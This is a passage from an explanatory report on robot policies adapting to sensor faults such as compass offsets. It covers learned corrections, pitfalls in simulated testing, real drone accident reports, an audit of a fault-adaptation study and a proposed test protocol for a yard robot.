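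In three simulated tasks, the correction earned 95, 66 and 70 percent of the reward that policies with full information earned. In a simple positioning task, it reached 99 percent of the best possible reward in one dimension but only 57 percent in six, because one number per step gives little information about a complicated situation. The correction also has to make movements that gather information, such as leaving the center of a racetrack to find out how the reward changes.

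Byrd and colleagues therefore use it as a temporary teacher. A new policy drives using the new observations, while the teacher supplies the action the new policy should have taken. In a racing game whose view changed from flat to three-dimensional, the new policy became nearly optimal within 70,000 steps.

At ten steps a second, that would take the yard robot almost two hours, during which a partly trained policy would control it. This method also ends with a different policy, so it loses the tested behavior that a residual would keep. It requires unchanged dynamics and a reward at nearly every step, and nobody has tried it on a physical robot.

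The reward can also contain the fault. In the racing game it was

r = e^(−d) · cos θ

where d is the distance to the next waypoint and θ the angle between the car's heading and the track. If a faulty compass supplied the heading, the teacher would pass the error on, much as a frozen reward predictor can.

### Tight limits and false triggers

Limiting the size of a correction can prevent full recovery even when the correction is in the right direction. Schiavi and colleagues also tested a simulated billiards player whose readings of the ball positions had a constant error. Without a limit, the learned corrections were unstable. When they could change the direction of each shot by at most 0.3°, the corrections restored much of the lost performance but not all of it. Ordinary retraining eventually restored all of it but took about ten times as long.

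A partial correction may be enough. If the yard robot has working beacons and can correct only 10° of a 15° offset, the remaining 5° hardly lengthens its drive. In the pole example with position feedback, canceling half of a 10° error would bring the cart's resting place back onto the track. But a robot with a 100° offset would still circle the post after a 10° correction.

Choosing when to start a correction is also hard. A 15° compass offset slows the yard robot's progress by only 3.4 percent, and a slope or soft ground could easily slow it more. A trigger sensitive enough to react to the fault would react to the terrain too. If the robot estimated its position by dead reckoning, the reward computed from that estimate wouldn't fall at all, so the correction would never start.

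The cerebellar-inspired controller's second trigger has a similar weakness, because a healthy robot performing at its best also stops improving. On the half-cheetah without a fault, the correction changed the average return by less than 0.5 percent. However, that test used an additional gate that compared the reward with a normal level the researchers had measured beforehand. On a new route, that level may be unknown.

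A residual that learns from people's corrections also needs examples of when to do nothing. *Compliant Residual DAgger* warns that a residual trained only on corrections can behave badly where none is needed, so its training data also include uncorrected moments, labeled with a correction of zero. *TRANSIC* (2024) trains a separate output that decides whether to apply the correction. Such decisions can add an unneeded correction or miss a needed one. On the marker task, Singh and colleagues' network recognized only 17 of the 36 held-out moments at which a person had started a correction.

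## How far can results from simulated faults be trusted?

Most of the recovery results described so far come from simulators, where researchers choose the fault, the data the robot receives and the measure of success. These choices can make a method look better than it would on a real robot. Accident reports also describe sensor failures that few simulated tests include.

### A typical test

A typical test has five steps:

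1. Researchers train a policy on a standard simulated robot, such as a cart-pole or a four-legged "ant", with working sensors.
2. They change one reading with a short formula, for example by adding 15° to every heading.
3. They keep the fault the same size until the episode ends.
4. Whenever the robot falls or crashes, the simulator returns it to the start at no cost.
5. The researchers average the reward over many episodes.

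The effect of a simulated fault depends heavily on how it varies over time, so a good result with a constant error doesn't guarantee a good result with a changing one. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) compared four learned cart-pole controllers while adding errors to their observations. Random noise had little effect, but a lasting error greatly reduced the reward even when it was fairly small. An error that lasted only two steps had no effect, however large. When the error repeatedly grew and dropped back, all four controllers struggled to keep the pole up.

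Sometimes a simulator's limits force researchers to simplify a fault. Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted to include floors with different amounts of friction, but their simulator couldn't give one apartment several kinds of floor, so they lengthened or shortened every forward step by 5, 10 or 15 centimeters for a whole episode. They acknowledge that a simulated fault only approximates the real one.

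### How sensors have failed on real drones

In 2021, a camera drone took off from a Sydney marina with its compass working normally, but magnetic interference made the compass fail about a second later. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Loss of control and collision with terrain involving DJI Inspire 2* (2022), the drone stopped responding to its pilot and accelerated to 94 kilometers per hour. It hit a hotel window about 330 meters away, and flying glass slightly injured a guest. The drone had flown from the same marina without trouble less than an hour earlier.

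A compass error can also depend on where the robot is. *Aerialtronics Altura Zenith ATX8* (2020), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes a drone that took off from a road bridge. Its compass readings changed by about 60° within a couple of seconds and stabilized about 10 meters up, so a correction learned on the bridge would have been wrong seconds later. The operator later found deviations of up to 140° over parts of the bridge, where high-voltage railway cables ran underneath (AAIB, 2020).

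Several things can go wrong at once. The AAIB found that a drone that crashed in London in 2020 had poor satellite positioning and a poor compass from the start of the flight, and had probably not set its home point correctly. This combination is especially difficult because methods for finding a compass offset usually depend on a correct position.

A sensor fault can also change which program controls the robot, whereas in most simulated tests the same policy stays in control throughout. AAIB's *DJI M600 Pro* describes how an error involving the satellite receiver and compass switched a surveying drone from automated flight to a mode that required manual control. The drone drifted with the wind and hit the roof of a house. AAIB also reports that another drone lost its heading reference to magnetic interference in 2021 and could not carry out the pilot's command to return home. The compass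 failure in Sydney disabled the automatic return as well.

Failures also don't always happen independently. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) describes two delivery drones that crashed four minutes apart. False readings from their laser distance sensors led the software to register a landing and shut off the propellers at heights of 66 and 56 meters. A software update had made the sensors more prone to false readings in rain. A spare sensor of the same type, running the same software, might have failed too. The previous model carried a backup sensor that these drones lacked.

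Engineers can also underestimate the range of normal conditions. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated a 2019 accident involving an experimental aircraft with eight lift motors. Engineers had used earlier vibration measurements to set the threshold at which the autopilot would detect ground contact. Stronger vibration in flight exceeded that threshold, so the autopilot detected ground contact and slowed the rotors in midair. A training range chosen from the faults measured so far could likewise be too narrow.

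These reports describe how sensors fail, but not how a learned controller would respond. They also overrepresent dramatic faults, because investigators study accidents. A compass that reads 5° too high for a year and only lengthens a few drives is unlikely to appear in an accident report. Such faults do occur on ground robots; Wagner and colleagues' off-road vehicle had a lasting heading error. The constant offset is therefore a realistic test case, but it shouldn't be the only one.

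### How a test can overstate success

A method has an advantage if its test faults come from the same range as its training faults. A policy trained on compass offsets between −15° and 15° has already encountered offsets very close to a test offset of 7.3°. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore ask other researchers not to train on the faults in their benchmark.

The simulator can also leak the true state to the policy. Suppose researchers add 15° to the yard robot's heading reading, but the policy also receives the direction of the post relative to the robot's body. A real robot without a camera would compute that direction from its faulty heading. If the simulator computes it from the true heading, the policy receives a correct direction that the real robot would not have. Researchers can avoid this by adding the fault to the raw sensor reading and recomputing every input that depends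 on it.

A reward computed from the true position leaks information in a similar way. Under dead reckoning, such a reward lets the yard robot find a compass offset that it can't detect from its readings. A test that provides this reward during adaptation can therefore make an impossible problem look easy.

Researchers can also tune a method on its test faults. If they try ten step sizes and report the best one for each fault, the result depends on a choice that an operator facing an unknown fault couldn't make.

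Many tests ignore the falls and detours that happen while a robot adapts, because they pause learning at intervals and score only the policy reached so far. Suppose the yard robot retrains for 50,000 steps, driving at one meter per second and taking ten steps per second. It covers 5 kilometers in that time. With working beacons, a 15° compass offset adds only 3.5 meters to each 100-meter drive, so the robot would need about 1,400 drives to save as much distance as it drove while retraining.

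Average scores can hide crashes. Suppose a direct drive earns 100 points, a detour 96 and a collision zero. A robot that always takes the detour averages 96. One that drives directly 97 times in 100 and collides the other three times averages 97, so it ranks higher.

Small tests can miss rare crashes altogether. If each run has a probability p of a crash, the probability of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an approximate upper limit for the crash rate:

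p ≈ 3/n

Thirty runs without a crash are therefore still compatible with a crash rate of nearly 10 percent.

Some scores even favor early failure. In one of Glossop's tests, a controller scored slightly better than its rivals under strong disturbances because it failed quickly. This can happen when the score adds up a penalty for each step. A controller that balances a pole for 250 steps with a penalty of 1 per step scores −250, while one that drops the pole after 20 steps with a penalty of 5 per step gets the better score of −100.

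### An audit of the six-fault study

Schoepp and colleagues tested whether two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), could adapt simulated robots to six hardware faults. PPO limits how far each update can change the policy. SAC reuses stored experience and rewards the policy for varying its actions.

Four of the faults affected one leg of the ant. The researchers restricted the movement of either its hip or its ankle, cut its lower leg in half, or left the broken half dangling from a loose joint. The other two were the robot arm's frozen shoulder sensor and slipping elbow, both described earlier. Only the shoulder fault was a sensor fault, and the sensor was frozen at the same value in every run.

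The researchers took several steps to avoid overstating how well their methods work. They chose the algorithms' settings using only the healthy robots, after trying at least 80 combinations. They repeated each experiment 30 times and reported confidence intervals. They also let the false shoulder angle affect the computed position of the hand, as it would on a real arm.

However, they tried four ways of starting the adaptation and used the best one for each fault when comparing PPO with SAC. The four ways combine two choices: whether the robot keeps its trained networks, and whether it keeps its recorded experience. The table shows how many learning steps each option saved on the arm, compared with discarding both and learning from scratch.

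| What the robot kept | Frozen shoulder sensor | Slipping elbow |
|---|---|---|
| PPO: networks, with or without experience | Did not catch up | 68% saved |
| PPO: experience only | Did not catch up | 8% more steps |
| SAC: networks and experience | Did not catch up | 93% saved |
| SAC: networks only | Did not catch up | 96% saved |
| SAC: experience only | 20% saved | 22% saved |

"Did not catch up" means that, within the period assessed, the robot did not perform as well as one that learned from scratch. Keeping the trained networks helped a lot with the slipping elbow but hurt performance with the frozen sensor, so an operator who couldn't tell which fault the arm had wouldn't know whether to keep them. Discarding them would also be more dangerous on a real robot, because an untrained policy would control the arm at first.

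Both algorithms explored throughout adaptation and received rewards. The study doesn't specify whether the arm's reward was based on the true position of its hand or the false one. The reported scores came from separate evaluation runs, not the attempts the robot learned from.

The abstract describes adaptation "within minutes", but this appears to mean computing time. On the ant, PPO ran 3 million steps in 30 minutes (about 1,700 per second), while SAC ran 1 million in 2.4 hours (about 120 per second). Both used the same robot, so the difference in speed must come from the computing. At ten steps per second, a real robot would need 83 hours to take 3 million steps.

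The comparison with earlier methods is also weak evidence. Two of Nagabandi and colleagues' methods reached a return of 430 on an ant with a disabled leg. PPO scored between 934 and 2,919 on the damaged ants before it had adapted. Much of the gap must therefore come from differences between the faults, the starting policies or the software, and Schoepp and colleagues acknowledge that these may have contributed.

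The study is good evidence that standard algorithms can learn to work around a frozen sensor when they have rewards and can fail as often as necessary, but it isn't evidence that a robot could do so in deployment. The researchers warn that current methods may not guarantee safe behavior during adaptation.

### Why simulated tests are still useful

Testing on real hardware can be hard. The six-fault study grew out of Schoepp's (2021) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning Algorithmic Adaptation to Machine Hardware Faults*, which describes the original plan to use Sony's robot dogs. The university owned two that each had a broken leg, and Schoepp's team taped half a pencil to one as a replacement. But a few seconds after a damaged robot began to walk, it beeped, collapsed and shut down. The team couldn't change the built-in safety software and eventually moved the work to simulation.

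Tests on real robots also take much longer than simulated ones. In the six-fault study, each set of 30 PPO runs with the ant would take a single real robot 57 years at ten steps per second. Misiek and colleagues spent two days collecting 44 outdoor walks and 54 homing tests with a healthy robot. Rain or unexpected computer restarts cut some of the test series short.

A simulator can repeat a fault exactly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues fixed the random numbers that determine the shape of a cracked lens, so every policy is tested with the same cracks in the same apartments. Researchers can also test faults that would be too dangerous to cause deliberately, such as a compass failure on a fast drone beside a hotel. And because the simulator contains the robot's true state, they can measure its errors without another sensor that might also be wrong.

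But a simulator can rank methods correctly only if it includes the fault that matters. For the humanoid dancer described earlier, a simulated test without lasting position errors would have favored the policy that did worse on the real robot.

The strongest evidence would come from applying the same fault, at the same size, in simulation and on a real robot. Fei and colleagues partly did this with their drone, but they tested only mild faults in real flights, so those flights can't confirm the simulated results for severe ones. Misiek and colleagues' outdoor robot reproduced the main behavior of their earlier simulation, which is encouraging, but they didn't introduce a sensor fault.

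### A test protocol for the compass problem

Engineers who want to know whether the yard robot can adapt to a faulty compass could begin by dividing the conditions into groups:

| Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Training | Constant compass offsets of up to 15° |
| Choosing settings | Constant offsets of 15° to 30°, slow drift |
| Final test | Offset of 60°, sudden change during a drive, stuck compass, magnet on the robot, interference near a steel door, compass offset with inaccurate beacons |
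| Check for false corrections | Healthy robot, side slope, soft ground |

The test itself could then follow these rules:

1. Fix all settings before running the final test, and use the same settings for every fault.
2. Apply each fault to the raw compass reading, and recompute every value that depends on it.
3. Don't tell the robot when the fault begins or which kind it is.
4. Allow only task actions, and provide no reward. Report results with a fixed probe separately.
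5. Compare each method with the frozen policy, with a program that estimates the offset from the direction of travel and subtracts it, and with a policy that receives the true heading.
6. Count everything the robot does after the fault begins, including probes, failed attempts and rescues by a person.
7. Report collisions separately for each fault. To support a claim that fewer than 1 percent of runs end in a collision, the robot needs about 300 runs without one.

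Researchers can also test for leaks from the simulator by removing the beacons and camera, placing the post at random positions on open ground, and making positive and negative offsets equally likely. The robot then has no information about the offset, so no method should dock more often than the frozen policy, except by chance. A method that does is probably receiving the true state from the simulator.

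For the main test with beacons, the cost over the first 100 drives could be

extra distance = Σ (distance driven − distance with a healthy compass)

With a 15° offset, a frozen policy that follows the simple steering rule drives 353 extra meters over the 100 drives. The forward-and-back probe described earlier reduces the extra distance to 13 meters, 10 for the probe itself and 3 from the remaining error of about 1.4°. Retraining for 50,000 steps requires 5,000 meters of driving before the first of the 100 drives.

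The final step is to repeat part of the test on a real robot, in a fenced yard with someone ready to stop it. Engineers could first add 15° to the compass reading in software, then turn the compass bracket by 15°, then attach a magnet. They should write down the simulator's predictions before each test. With 30 drives per method, they could confirm a difference of 50 percentage points in success rates, but not a difference of 10. If the predictions hold for the turned bracket but not for the magnet, the simulator is reliable enough for constant offsets but needs a better model of magnetic interference.
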